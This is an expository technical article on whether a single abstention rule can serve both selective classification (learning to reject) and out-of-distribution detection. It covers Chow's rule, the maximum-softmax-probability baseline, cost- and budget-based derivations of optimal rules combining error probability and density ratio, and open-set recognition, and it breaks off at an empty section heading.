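# Learning to Reject and Out-of-Distribution Detection: Whether One Rule for Abstaining Can Serve Both

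## Two reasons for a classifier to abstain

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. In many applications it may also abstain, also called rejecting the input, which means that it returns no label and the case passes to a person or another system. Engineers have studied this option since the 1950s. The research has since split into two fields, each of which studies a different reason for abstaining.

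Suppose a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs is given two new photographs. One shows a cat or dog too blurred to identify, and the other shows an aeroplane in perfect focus. One of the classifier's two labels is correct for the blurred animal, but either is about as likely to be wrong as right. Neither label is correct for the aeroplane, so any answer is an error. A sharper picture would show whether the animal is a cat or a dog, but it wouldn't make either label correct for the aeroplane.

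The blurred animal is an in-distribution (ID) input, which comes from the distribution that produced the training data. The aeroplane is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, or outlier, which comes from some other distribution. Learning to reject, also known as selective classification, means abstaining on ID inputs that the classifier is likely to get wrong. OOD detection means telling OOD inputs from ID inputs. A classifier in use will usually meet both OOD inputs and ID inputs it is likely to get wrong, which raises the question of whether one rule for abstaining can serve for both.

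### The softmax score and the usual measures

A neural network classifier computes a number, called a logit, for each label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all labels. The largest of these probabilities is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Under the simplest reject rule, the classifier abstains when the MSP is below a threshold.

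Suppose the blurred animal produces logits of 2.0 for "cat" and 1.8 for "dog". The MSP is then 0.55, and a threshold of 0.8 rejects the picture. Suppose the aeroplane produces 1.0 and −2.0. The MSP is then 0.95, and the classifier returns "cat". The MSP depends only on the difference between the two logits, so logits of 11 and 8 would also give 0.95. Weak evidence for a cat can therefore produce a high MSP if the evidence for a dog is much weaker. The position paper *Position: supervised classifiers answer the wrong questions for OOD detection* uses the same two classes to argue that a classifier trained only on ID classes cannot be expected to identify outliers. How often outliers receive a high MSP varies considerably between datasets.

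Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If a classifier answers 800 of 1,000 photographs and gets 40 of the 800 wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 5%. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to reach a chosen coverage, which is to compute the confidence score on held-out data and place the threshold at the matching percentile, such as the 20th for 80% coverage.

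Two further measures don't require choosing a threshold. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scores would give 50%, and a perfect ordering gives 100%. For example, suppose a classifier labels four photographs, ranked from highest to lowest MSP, and gets all but the third right. The selective risk is 0 after one answer, 0 after two, 1/3 after three and 1/4 after four, so the AURC is about 0.15. Two of the three correctly labelled photographs rank above the wrongly labelled one, so the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers is 67%. If the wrongly labelled photograph ranked last, the AURC would fall to about 0.06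 and the AUROC would rise to 100%. The AURC still wouldn't reach zero, because it also depends on how many errors the classifier makes, while the AUROC depends only on the ordering.

### The two objectives

*Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024) sets the two objectives side by side. Here h(x) is the label the classifier gives to input x, and y is the true label. The system rejects x when r(x) = 1 and answers when r(x) = 0. P is probability under the ID distribution, Q is probability under the OOD distribution, and b is a budget between 0 and 1.

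- Learning to reject: choose h and r to minimise P(y ≠ h(x) and r(x) = 0), subject to P(r(x) = 1) ≤ b.
- OOD detection: choose r to minimise Q(r(x) = 0), subject to P(r(x) = 1) ≤ b.

In words, learning to reject seeks the fewest errors on answered ID inputs, and OOD detection seeks the fewest outliers accepted. The constraint is the same in both: the system may reject at most a share b of ID inputs. (Older formulations of learning to reject minimise the selective risk itself, which divides the error term by the coverage. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that both versions have the same optimal solution.)

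The objective for OOD detection includes neither y nor h, so it does not measure whether the classifier's labels are right. Rejecting a blurred cat that the classifier would have called a dog is correct in learning to reject but a false alarm in OOD detection. OOD detection does reward rejecting the aeroplane, but the objective for learning to reject does not include Q, so a system that answers "cat" to every aeroplane is not penalised. A variant called labelled OOD detection also measures the accuracy of h.

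Each objective also has its own best rule. The rule for learning to reject is easiest to derive when each rejection carries a fixed penalty instead of counting against a budget. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) gives this version, in which the total loss includes a penalty c for every rejection and the expected loss of every answer. Because the total is a sum over inputs, the system can decide on each input separately. Let e(x), the error probability, be one minus the true ID probability of the most likely label at x. If each error has a loss of 1, answering x has an expected loss of e(x) and rejecting it has a loss of c, so the best policy, known as Chow's rule, is to reject when e(x) exceeds c. At c = 0.2, the rule rejects every input whose most likely label has a probability below 0.8. With a budget, the system ranks inputs in the same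 order and sets the threshold where the budget runs out.

OOD detection depends on the density ratio g(x), which is the density of x under the OOD distribution divided by its density under the ID distribution. The best detector rejects the inputs with the highest g(x), because this removes the most outliers for each ID input wrongly rejected. The blurred animal has an e(x) near 0.5 and, if blurred animals are common in the training data, an unremarkable g(x). The aeroplane has a very high g(x), but its e(x) has little meaning because there is almost no ID data near it from which to learn a label probability.

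If a classifier's softmax probabilities are accurate, one minus the MSP equals e(x), and a threshold on the MSP is Chow's rule. The MSP has no similar justification as an estimate of g(x). It became the standard score for OOD detection for historical and practical reasons, which go back to a problem in reading printed characters.

### From Chow's rule to the softmax baseline

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the recognition of characters damaged by poor printing and by noise in the device as a problem in statistical decision theory. He proposed minimising either the expected cost or the error rate at a given rejection rate. These two criteria correspond to the price and the budget above. He assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, and assumed that the style of the characters and the statistics of the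 noise were known. The theory therefore covers a smudged 3 that could be an 8, but it does not cover a symbol from another alphabet. In 1970, Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections, and many later papers cite that work as the start of the field.

The second reason for abstaining entered the statistical literature as a test applied before Chow's. Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012), in *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*, credit Dubuisson and Masson (1993) as the first to put a threshold on the mixture density, the overall density of the training classes at x. An input in a region of very low density belongs to none of the classes, and the system rejects it before comparing them. Dubuisson and Masson called this distance rejection and contrasted it with ambiguity rejection, their term for the case Chow had treated.

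Le Capitaine and Frélicot also explain that class probabilities cannot easily serve both reasons for abstaining, because they must sum to one. For example, an input far from both cats and dogs might have a density of one in a hundred thousand under the cat class and one in ten million under the dog class. If the two classes are equally common, the probability of "cat" is 99%, which hides the fact that both densities are tiny. Scores that measure the distance to each class separately keep that information, since all of them can be low at once. Le Capitaine and Frélicot prefer fewer thresholds, which are statistically better and easier to tune, unless an additional one improves performance. Their own method uses a single threshold to decide whether an input belongs to no class, one class or several.

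*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), makes the same division under the names ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection, and examines the causes of each. Ambiguity arises where classes overlap, for example because the data lack a feature that would tell them apart. It also arises where the model is too simple for the true boundary, as when a straight line has to separate classes that meet along a curve. More training data removes neither kind of ambiguity. The survey's definition of ambiguity is therefore somewhat broader than a high e(x), which covers only the overlap. Novelty arises when the training data do not cover every situation, a sensor breaks, someone deliberately tries to mislead the classifier, or the world gradually changes and brings in new kinds of input.

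The division also affects how engineers build the system. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish a separated rejector, which filters inputs before they reach the classifier, from a dependent rejector, which uses the classifier's output. A separated rejector suits novelty because it only needs to compare an input with the training data, but it typically cannot handle ambiguity because it has no access to the classifier's uncertainty. A dependent rejector makes ambiguity rejection possible, but it is only as good as the classifier's confidence measure. An MSP threshold is a dependent rejector, so using it for OOD detection means relying on a component suited to ambiguity to detect novelty as well.

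In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed using the MSP to predict both whether a classifier had made an error and whether an input came from another distribution. They tested both uses on images, text and speech. The table gives results from several of their classifiers. The two AUROC columns show how well the MSP separates errors from correct answers and outliers from ID inputs. The other two columns give the mean MSP of the errors and of the outliers.

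| Training data | Outliers | AUROC, errors | AUROC, outliers | Mean MSP, errors | Mean MSP, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | SUN (photographs of scenes) | 93% | 95% | 80% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | SUN | 87% | 91% | 66% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 87% | 88% | 66% | 77% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | notMNIST (printed letters) | 97% | 85% | 86% | 92% |
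| IMDB (film reviews) | Customer reviews of products | 82% | 95% | 74% | 62% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 89% | 75% | 53% | 65% |
| Wall Street Journal (parts of speech) | Weblogs | 96% | 61% | 71% | 93% |

Every AUROC is above chance, and most are high for a score that requires no extra computation. The weakest result is for weblogs, which Hendrycks and Gimpel describe as unusually close to the training data. They warned against reading the MSP as a true probability. The digit classifier gave random noise an average MSP of 91%. They claimed only that correct answers tend to score higher than errors and outliers do.

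These results do not show that one threshold can serve both tasks, because Hendrycks and Gimpel ran the tasks separately and used measures that need no threshold. In the last two columns, the scene photographs tested on CIFAR-100 have a lower mean MSP than the classifier's own errors, while the noise images have a higher one. The printed letters, the other newsgroups and the weblogs also have higher means than the errors. A threshold that accepts most correct answers and rejects many errors may therefore accept a large share of one kind of outlier and reject most of another, though the means are not enough to determine those shares. The outlier test may also have excluded misclassified ID images, which would then have counted neither for nor against the detector. According to the paper's general description, the ID side contains only correctly classified examples, but the section on images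 refers to the whole test set. In the tests against noise, the ID share of the images falls from 50% for MNIST to 43% for CIFAR-100 as the classifier's error rate rises, which fits the general description better.

Even so, five years later *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) rated the MSP baseline as hard to beat for general use. The survey credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the phrase "out-of-distribution detection". It also concluded from their work that a detector does not need to model the density of the inputs. Dubuisson and Masson had based their outlier test on that density, so the field had moved from two scores back to one.

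### The question of 2023

In January 2023, four researchers at Google asked in the title of a paper whether all abstentions are created equal. Learning to reject and OOD detection shared a baseline, and the researchers wanted to know how far the two were also the same problem. By July the paper had a new title, *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023), and focused on the joint task, in which a system should reject both outliers and ID inputs that it is likely to misclassify. Narasimhan and colleagues took the name of this task, selective classification with OOD detection (SCOD), from Xia and Bouganis, who had introduced it in 2022. Kim and colleagues had called much the same thing "unknown detection" a year earlier. In the retitled paper, Narasimhan and colleagues answer the original question with a no.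 They describe the two reasons for abstaining as subtly different, and the best rule they derive for the joint task uses both e(x) and g(x).

*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* draws the boundary by type of error. It observes that classical selective classification targets errors on ID inputs, while current OOD detection targets inputs whose true label is not among the known classes, and it argues that a deployed system has to control all its types of error jointly. Researchers still mostly measure them separately. According to *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026), even the method that Xia and Bouganis designed for both purposes is evaluated separately on ID and OOD data.

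### Three meanings of "one rule"

Whether one rule can serve both purposes depends on what counts as one rule. In the narrowest sense, one rule means rejecting x when a single standard score, such as its MSP, falls below a threshold t. This is the simplest arrangement, and it works to the extent that ambiguous inputs and outliers both score low. In the cat-and-dog example, it rejects the blurred animal, which scores 0.55, but accepts the aeroplane, which scores 0.95. Any threshold high enough to reject the aeroplane would also reject every cat and dog that scores below 0.95.

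A broader sense allows two scores, one for the chance that the label is wrong and one for the chance that the input is an outlier. A formula combines them into one number, which has one threshold. The aeroplane's outlier score can then outweigh its high MSP. However, somebody has to choose the formula, and so decide how much a suspicion that the input is an outlier should count against confidence in its label. The combined number alone also doesn't show which score caused a rejection.

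In the remaining sense, the system has two scores, each with its own threshold, and rejects an input that fails either test. Dubuisson and Masson used an arrangement of this kind. The blurred animal fails the confidence test and the aeroplane fails the density test, so the reason for each rejection is clear. The drawback is a second threshold, which can't be set independently of the first because every ID photograph that the density test rejects uses up part of the budget b that the two tests share.

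## Decision theory: the best rule when both kinds of input occur

The joint task, SCOD, needs an objective that penalises both errors on ID inputs and accepted outliers. Narasimhan and colleagues choose the label h(x) and the decision r(x) to minimise

(1 − c_in − c_out) P(y ≠ h(x) and r(x) = 0) + c_in P(r(x) = 1) + c_out Q(r(x) = 0).

P and Q again stand for probability under the ID and OOD distributions. The formula adds up the share of ID inputs that the system answers wrongly, the share of ID inputs that it rejects and the share of outliers that it answers. The costs c_in and c_out are the weights on rejected ID inputs and answered outliers, and errors get the remaining weight. With c_in = 0.1 and c_out = 0.2, for example, errors have a weight of 0.7. Rejecting an outlier costs nothing, and answering one always costs the same, whatever label the classifier gives it. (Some benchmarks instead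 count only wrong answers as failures.)

### Deriving the rule at a single input

As in the derivation of Chow's rule, the total loss is a sum over inputs, so the best rule is to choose the option with the lower loss at each x. Let P(x) and Q(x) be the densities of x under the two distributions.

- Rejecting x costs c_in P(x), because a rejection has a cost only if the input is ID.
- Answering x costs (1 − c_in − c_out) P(x) e(x) + c_out Q(x), which is the cost of errors on ID inputs plus the cost of answering outliers.

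The cost of answering here means the cost of giving the most likely label. Any other label would raise the cost of errors and leave the other costs unchanged. The possibility of outliers therefore affects whether the system should answer, but not which label it should give.

The system should reject x when answering costs more than rejecting. Dividing both costs by P(x) turns Q(x)/P(x) into the density ratio g(x) and gives the best rule:

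reject x when (1 − c_in − c_out) e(x) + c_out g(x) > c_in.

If P(x) is zero, x must be an outlier, so the system should reject it. This is one rule in the sense that it combines two scores in one formula and applies one threshold. It assumes that the system knows e(x) and g(x), but g(x) is hard to estimate because the training data contain no outliers.

Both of the older rules are special cases. If c_out = 0, answering an outlier carries no penalty, and the rule becomes e(x) > c_in/(1 − c_in). This is Chow's rule, with a threshold equal to the penalty for a rejection divided by the penalty for an error. For example, c_in = 1/6 gives the threshold of 0.2 used earlier. If c_in + c_out = 1, errors have no weight, and the rule becomes g(x) > c_in/c_out, which is the density-ratio test for outliers.

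Narasimhan and colleagues also describe the rule as an MSP threshold that changes from one input to the next. Solving for e(x) shows that the system should reject x when

e(x) > [c_in − c_out g(x)] / (1 − c_in − c_out).

With c_in = 0.1 and c_out = 0.2, the classifier answers at g(x) = 0 only if its top label has a probability of at least 0.857. At g(x) = 0.3 the threshold is 0.943, and above g(x) = 0.5 the classifier abstains whatever the probability. The threshold rises as the input looks more like an outlier, whereas a standard MSP rule uses the same threshold at every value of g(x).

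### A worked example

The table applies the rule to four inputs. A resembles the blurred animal, with a fairly high error probability and a low density ratio. B resembles the aeroplane: the classifier is confident, but the OOD density is three times the ID density. C is a fairly clear, familiar input, and D lies between these cases. In both score columns c_in is 0.1, so the system rejects any input that scores above 0.1.

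| Input | e(x) | g(x) | Score, c_out = 0.2 | Score, c_out = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.150 | 0.105 |
| B | 0.01 | 3.00 | 0.607 | 1.504 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.116 | 0.182 |

For A at c_out = 0.2, the score is 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.15. Only C scores below 0.1, so the system answers C and rejects the other three.

No threshold on the MSP gives this result. B has an MSP of 0.99 and C has one of 0.95, so any threshold that accepts C also accepts B. A threshold on the density ratio fails on A instead, because A has a lower g(x) than C and is accepted whenever C is.

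Keeping the formula fixed doesn't work either, because the order of the inputs depends on the costs. A scores higher than D when c_out is 0.2 and lower when c_out is 0.5. The system rejects both inputs when c_in is 0.1, but the order affects its decisions if c_in rises to 0.12. With c_out = 0.2, A then scores 0.146 and D scores 0.114, so the system should reject A and answer D. With c_out = 0.5, A scores 0.101 and D scores 0.180, so it should answer A and reject D. No single ranking of inputs can produce both decisions, whatever the threshold. A system with one combined score therefore has to adjust the formula as well as the threshold whenever the costs change.

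### Why two separate thresholds can miss the best rule

A system with a threshold on each score can handle the four inputs above. If it answers only when e(x) is at most 0.06 and g(x) is at most 0.2, it answers C alone. In general, however, two thresholds cannot reproduce the best rule.

With the original costs, c_in = 0.1 and c_out = 0.2, the best rule answers an input at (e(x), g(x)) = (0.13, 0), which scores 0.091, and one at (0, 0.45), which scores 0.09. To answer both, a system with separate thresholds on e(x) and g(x) must allow an e(x) of at least 0.13 and a g(x) of at least 0.45. It then also answers an input at (0.13, 0.45), which scores 0.181 and which the best rule rejects. On a chart with e(x) and g(x) as axes, the best rule answers the inputs inside a triangle, while a system with two thresholds answers those inside a rectangle.

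Other costs would not remove the problem. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) explain why with an exchange argument in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*. Suppose a system answers whenever e(x) is at most 0.15 and g(x) is at most 0.5. It answers inputs with (e, g) = (0.13, 0.45) but rejects those at (0.16, 0) and (0, 0.55). Suppose it now rejects some inputs at (0.13, 0.45) and answers the same number of ID inputs from the other two points, half from each. The newly answered ID inputs have an average error probability of 0.08 instead of 0.13, and an average density ratio of 0.275 instead of 0.45. The system answers as many ID inputs as before but makes fewer errors and accepts fewer outliers.

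Franc and colleagues use exchanges like this to prove that the best rule must separate answered inputs from rejected ones with a straight line in e(x) and g(x). The system may answer some inputs on the line and reject others. A curved boundary is therefore not the best in general either. SIRC, which Xia and Bouganis designed for the joint task, multiplies its two scores, and Narasimhan and colleagues point out that the best rule does not have that form.

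The loss from using two thresholds depends on where a system's inputs lie. It is small if few inputs are both somewhat ambiguous and somewhat unusual, because the corner of the rectangle outside the triangle is then nearly empty. The proofs show that a loss is possible, but they do not give its size for real data.

### A budget for all rejections

In practice, an organisation may know how many cases its staff can review but not what a rejection costs. Narasimhan and colleagues therefore begin with a budget and derive the costs from it. Their objective is to minimise

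(1 − c_fn) P(y ≠ h(x) and r(x) = 0) + c_fn Q(r(x) = 0),

where c_fn, between 0 and 1, is the weight on answered outliers. The system may reject at most a share b of all the inputs it meets. This budget differs from the one in the two separate objectives, which counted only rejected ID inputs. Here a rejected outlier also uses up budget, as it would if a person had to look at every rejected case.

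The standard way to solve such a problem is to replace the budget with a price λ for each rejection and raise the price until the system keeps to the budget. Let π_in be the share of ID inputs among all inputs in use. Rejecting x now costs λ[π_in P(x) + (1 − π_in) Q(x)], while answering it costs (1 − c_fn) P(x) e(x) + c_fn Q(x). Comparing the two and dividing by P(x) gives the rule:

reject x when (1 − c_fn) e(x) + [c_fn − λ(1 − π_in)] g(x) > λπ_in.

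The rule still uses a weighted sum of e(x) and g(x), but the weight on g(x) now depends on λ. A tighter budget raises λ, which lowers the weight on g(x). The budget therefore changes the order in which the system rejects inputs as well as how many it rejects.

The weight can even be negative, in which case a higher density ratio favours answering. Suppose half of all inputs are outliers, c_fn is 0.1 and the budget gives λ = 0.6. The system then rejects x when 0.9 e(x) − 0.2 g(x) > 0.3. An ambiguous input with e(x) = 0.4 and g(x) = 0 scores 0.36, so the system rejects it. An equally ambiguous input with g(x) = 1 scores 0.16, so the system answers it, although it is more likely to be an outlier. Rejecting outliers uses up the budget, and with these values the system reduces the total loss more by using that budget to reject ambiguous ID inputs.

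The weight on g(x) can become negative only at some settings. Per unit of budget, rejecting an input that is certainly an outlier reduces the loss by c_fn/(1 − π_in), and rejecting one that is certainly ID reduces it by (1 − c_fn) e(x)/π_in. In the example, these reductions are 0.2 and 1.8 e(x), so rejecting the ID input is the better use of the budget whenever e(x) exceeds about 0.11. The weight becomes negative only when λ exceeds the reduction from rejecting an outlier, which requires some ID inputs to give a larger reduction than outliers do. In their main experiments, Narasimhan and colleagues set c_fn to 0.75 and test on equal numbers of ID inputs and outliers. Rejecting an outlier then reduces the loss by 1.5 and rejecting an ID input reduces it by at most 0.5, so the weight stays non-negative. The reversal is a risk mainly when the penalty for accepting outliers is small or when most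 inputs are outliers.

This formulation requires a value for π_in, which Narasimhan and colleagues suggest estimating from past records of the system's inputs. It also requires a value of λ that uses the budget exactly. They prove that one exists if the densities and class probabilities vary continuously from one input to the next. Otherwise, they recommend the λ that comes closest to the budget.

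### A minimum share of answered ID inputs

A different constraint keeps the weight on g(x) from becoming negative. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, require the system to answer at least a given share k of ID inputs and place no limit on how many outliers it rejects. Subject to that constraint, the system minimises

(1 − α) × (error rate among answered ID inputs) + α × (share of outliers answered),

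where α, between 0 and 1, is the relative cost of answering an outlier. For α below 1, the best rule ranks inputs by

e(x) + [αk/(1 − α)] g(x),

and rejects those above a threshold. (Franc and colleagues use the expected loss of the classifier's label in place of e(x). The two are equal when the classifier gives the most likely label and every error has a loss of 1.) If α = 1, only outliers matter, and the score is g(x) alone.

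The weight follows from the definition of the error rate. Answering more ID inputs than required would not improve the objective, so the system answers a share of exactly k. The error rate among answered inputs is therefore the share of all ID inputs answered wrongly, divided by k. Multiplying the objective by k/(1 − α) removes the division and leaves a weight of αk/(1 − α) on outliers. Unlike the weight under a budget for all rejections, this one contains no unknown quantity, so the designer can calculate it in advance.

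The order of the inputs still changes with k. With α = 0.5 and k = 0.2, for example, the weight on g(x) is 0.2. Input A from the table scores 0.21 and input D scores 0.14, so D is safer to answer. At k = 0.9 the weight is 0.9, A scores 0.245 and D scores 0.35, so A is safer. Evaluations often fix a score and move its threshold to produce a curve of risk against coverage, but a single fixed score cannot in general be best at every point on that curve, even if α stays the same.

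A system must sometimes choose at random whether to answer an input that scores exactly at the threshold. Suppose it must answer 80% of ID inputs, and that 70% of ID inputs score below the threshold and 20% score exactly at it. The system meets the target by answering each tied input with probability one half. If scores vary continuously, exact ties are usually so rare that the choice makes no difference. The score has the same form for a classifier that does not always give the most likely label, as long as the system uses the expected loss of the label the classifier gives. An engineer can therefore train the classifier first and build the rejection rule around it.

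Franc and colleagues prefer this constraint partly because it does not involve π_in, which is usually unknown and can change over time. However, it does not limit the workload. If outliers suddenly become common, the system will reject many more inputs, and someone may have to review them all. A limit on total rejections prevents that, but the best rule then depends on the share of outliers.

### Three reject-option models

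Franc and colleagues (2023) examine three other ways to define a system's goal. They prove that a score of the form e(x) + μg(x) is optimal under each definition, and that only the weight μ and the threshold differ.

The cost-based model attaches a price to each individual outcome instead of to rates within each distribution. Let ε₁ be the cost of rejecting an ID input, ε₂ the cost of answering an outlier and ε₃ the cost of rejecting an outlier, which must be lower than ε₂. The best rule is to reject x when

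e(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) [(1 − π_in)/π_in] g(x) > ε₁.

The rule depends on the share of outliers because rare outliers contribute little to the average loss per input. Suppose ε₁ = 0.1, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 0. If 1% of inputs are outliers, the weight on g(x) is about 0.01, and input B from the earlier table scores 0.04. The system should answer it, because B has only about a 3% chance of being an outlier despite its density ratio of 3. If half of all inputs are outliers, B scores 3.01 and the system should reject it.

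Franc and colleagues consider such costs hard to set, because errors and rejections often have no common unit. Their bounded TPR-FPR model replaces the costs with two limits. The system must answer at least a given share of ID inputs (the true positive rate, or TPR) and at most a given share of outliers (the false positive rate, or FPR). Within those limits, it minimises the error rate among the ID inputs it answers. The limits determine μ. If ranking inputs by e(x) alone keeps the share of answered outliers within its limit, μ is zero and Chow's ranking is the best. A stricter limit on outliers requires a positive μ. No rule can meet certain pairs of limits, so the designer has to check what is achievable before choosing them.

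The bounded precision-recall model instead limits the proportion of outliers among the answered inputs. Precision is the share of answered inputs that are ID, and recall is the share of ID inputs that are answered. For a given recall and a given share of outliers among the inputs received in use, a minimum precision is equivalent to a maximum share of outliers answered. For example, if a quarter of all inputs are outliers and the system answers 70% of ID inputs, it can answer at most 23% of outliers while keeping precision at or above 90%.

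The table sets these models beside the earlier formulations. Dividing each rule by its weight on e(x) makes the weights on g(x) comparable.

| What the designer specifies | Weight on g(x) relative to e(x) | Does the best rule depend on the share of outliers? |
|---|---|---|
| Costs on rates: c_in and c_out | c_out/(1 − c_in − c_out) | No |
| A budget for all rejections, and c_fn | [c_fn − λ(1 − π_in)]/(1 − c_fn) | Yes |
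| A minimum share k of ID inputs answered, and α | αk/(1 − α) | No |
| Costs on single outcomes: ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ | (ε₂ − ε₃)(1 − π_in)/π_in | Yes |
| Minimum TPR and maximum FPR | Follows from the limits | No |
| Minimum precision and recall | Follows from the limits | Yes |

To illustrate the two models with limits, Franc and colleagues use artificial data for which they can calculate e(x) and g(x) exactly. Each input is a single number. Three ID classes have bell-shaped distributions centred on −1, 1 and 3, and the outliers cluster tightly around 3, the centre of the third class. A classifier is fairly confident there, so a low e(x) does not rule out an outlier. A quarter of all inputs are outliers, and the system must answer at least 70% of ID inputs. The table gives error rates among answered ID inputs and the AUROC for separating outliers from ID inputs.

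| Score | Error rate, at most 20% of outliers answered | Error rate, precision at least 90% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| g(x) alone | 15.7% | 15.7% | 88% |
| e(x) + 0.2 g(x) | 14.3% | 14.3% | 86% |
| e(x) alone | Cannot meet the limits | Cannot meet the limits | 76% |
| e(x) + μg(x), with μ adjusted to the limits | 13.3% | 12.9% | 88% |

Among the scores with a fixed formula, g(x) used by itself has the highest AUROC. It also has the highest error rate of the scores that meet the limits, which AUROC does not reflect because it ignores the classifier's labels. The score with an adjustable μ has a lower error rate under the precision limit because that limit allows 23% of outliers to be accepted instead of 20%. The looser limit makes no difference to scores with a fixed formula, because the requirement to answer 70% of ID inputs already determines their thresholds.

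The adjustable score includes the other three as special cases, so it could not have done worse than any of them. In this example, adjusting μ reduces the error rate by only 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points compared with a fixed weight of 0.2, even with perfect knowledge of both distributions. A reasonable fixed weight can therefore come fairly close to the best rule, although this is a single constructed case.

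### Extending the reasoning to open-set recognition

Narasimhan and colleagues show that the MSP can fail completely in open-set recognition, where the outliers belong to classes left out of the training data, even though these classes are often related to the known ones. Suppose the full set of classes is cats, dogs and foxes, and the training data contain no foxes. For one photograph, the true probabilities are 0.09 for "cat", 0.01 for "dog" and 0.90 for "fox". A classifier trained only on cats and dogs has to divide all the probability between those two, so it gives "cat" a probability of 0.90, which is the photograph's MSP. For a second photograph, the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so the MSP is 0.6. An MSP threshold would therefore reject the second photograph, which is certainly not a fox, before the first, which probably is.

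In the most extreme example, all the known classes are equally likely at every input. With ten known classes, the MSP is then always 0.1, whatever the probability of the missing class, so any threshold accepts every input or rejects every input. These constructed cases prove that an MSP threshold has no general guarantee, but they don't show how often it fails in practice.

*Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) applies the comparison of costs to systems that have already decided whether to accept an input. A face recognition system, for example, compares a photograph with a gallery of known people, accepts the best match if the similarity is high enough, and otherwise declares the person unknown. The paper leaves these decisions unchanged and adds a score, MPRisk, that ranks them by risk so that a human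 reviewer can check the most doubtful ones. Rejecting an ID input has a fixed cost in the joint objective above, whereas here a rejection is a claim that the person is unknown, which can be wrong.

The score is based on the probabilities that the input belongs to each person in the gallery or to an unknown person. If the system accepts the input, the risk is the probability that the person is unknown (false acceptance) plus the probability that the person is someone else in the gallery (misidentification). For example, if the best match has a probability of 0.6, the other people in the gallery have a total of 0.1 and an unknown person has 0.3, the risk of accepting is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. If the system rejects the input, the risk is the probability that the person is in the gallery (false rejection). When these errors are weighted equally, the risk is the probability that the decision is wrong,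 which Chow's rule compares with the penalty for a rejection.

For an accepted input, this calculation leads back to the linear rule. Erlygin and colleagues give known and unknown identities equal prior probability, so the probability that the decision is wrong is [e(x) + g(x)]/[1 + g(x)]. Referring the decision to a person when this probability exceeds a threshold t is equivalent to referring it when e(x) + (1 − t) g(x) > t. The cost-based model gives the same rule when half the inputs are outliers, an answered outlier costs 1 and every referral costs t. To obtain g(x), the method represents each input as a point on a sphere and assumes that unknown identities are spread evenly over it.

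The three risks don't account for some false rejections caused by poor images. A badly blurred photograph of someone in the gallery may resemble none of the stored images, so the system assigns a probability close to one that the person is unknown, and the estimated risk of a false rejection is close to zero. Erlygin and colleagues therefore add a penalty for rejections in which the evidence doesn't favor any particular unknown identity, often because the image is poor. To calculate this penalty, they treat unknown people as a continuous range of possible identities instead of a single "unknown" class. The "mixed prior" in the title combines this range with the separate known identities.

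The researchers' earlier method, HolUE, measured how far the evidence had moved the probabilities from their starting values, which is different from the risk of error. Suppose a gallery holds 1,000 people. In the first case, two people have a probability of 50% each. In the second, one person has 60% and the other 999 share the remaining 40% equally. The evidence has moved the probabilities further in the first case, yet naming either of the two people carries a 50% chance of error, compared with 40% for naming the most likely person in the second. HolUE used an additional trained model to correct such reversals. MPRisk instead multiplies its four components by weights that the researchers tune on separate data with known errors.

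Erlygin and colleagues tested MPRisk on nine image, audio and text benchmarks. They measured how well it orders decisions for checking, with 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one. On a face recognition benchmark, with the system set to accept 10% of unknown faces, MPRisk scored 0.44 with equal weights and 0.83 with tuned weights, compared with 0.81 for HolUE and 0.75 for the MSP. Equal weights should give the best order for detecting errors of any kind if the underlying probabilities are accurate. But with the system set to accept 5%, equal weights had an AUROC of 81% on that task, compared with 89% for tuned weights. The probabilities were therefore probably inaccurate, and tuning partly compensated for this.

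The useful weights also varied between datasets. On questions from Yahoo Answers, when the system accepted 10% of unknown inputs, the risk of false rejection alone scored 0.66, as much as the tuned combination. On encyclopaedia topics from DBPedia, with that rate set to 30%, the same risk scored −0.27 and the risk of false acceptance alone scored 0.92. Tuning for one overall measure can also leave the rarer error poorly detected. On Yahoo Answers, where almost all errors were false rejections, the tuned score detected false acceptances with an AUROC of only 20%, far worse than chance, and HolUE did better overall. Erlygin and colleagues suggest tuning the weights to the actual costs of each application, but they did not test what happens when those costs, or the people in the gallery, change after tuning.

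## Learning theory: what in-distribution data cannot reveal

Labelled ID data are enough to learn the error probability e(x), one of the two quantities in the best rule for the joint task. The other, the density ratio g(x), also depends on where outliers occur, which cannot be learned from ID data. This limit applies even in open-set recognition, where one might expect the classifier's probabilities to contain some information about a missing class that resembles the known ones.

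### A class missing from training

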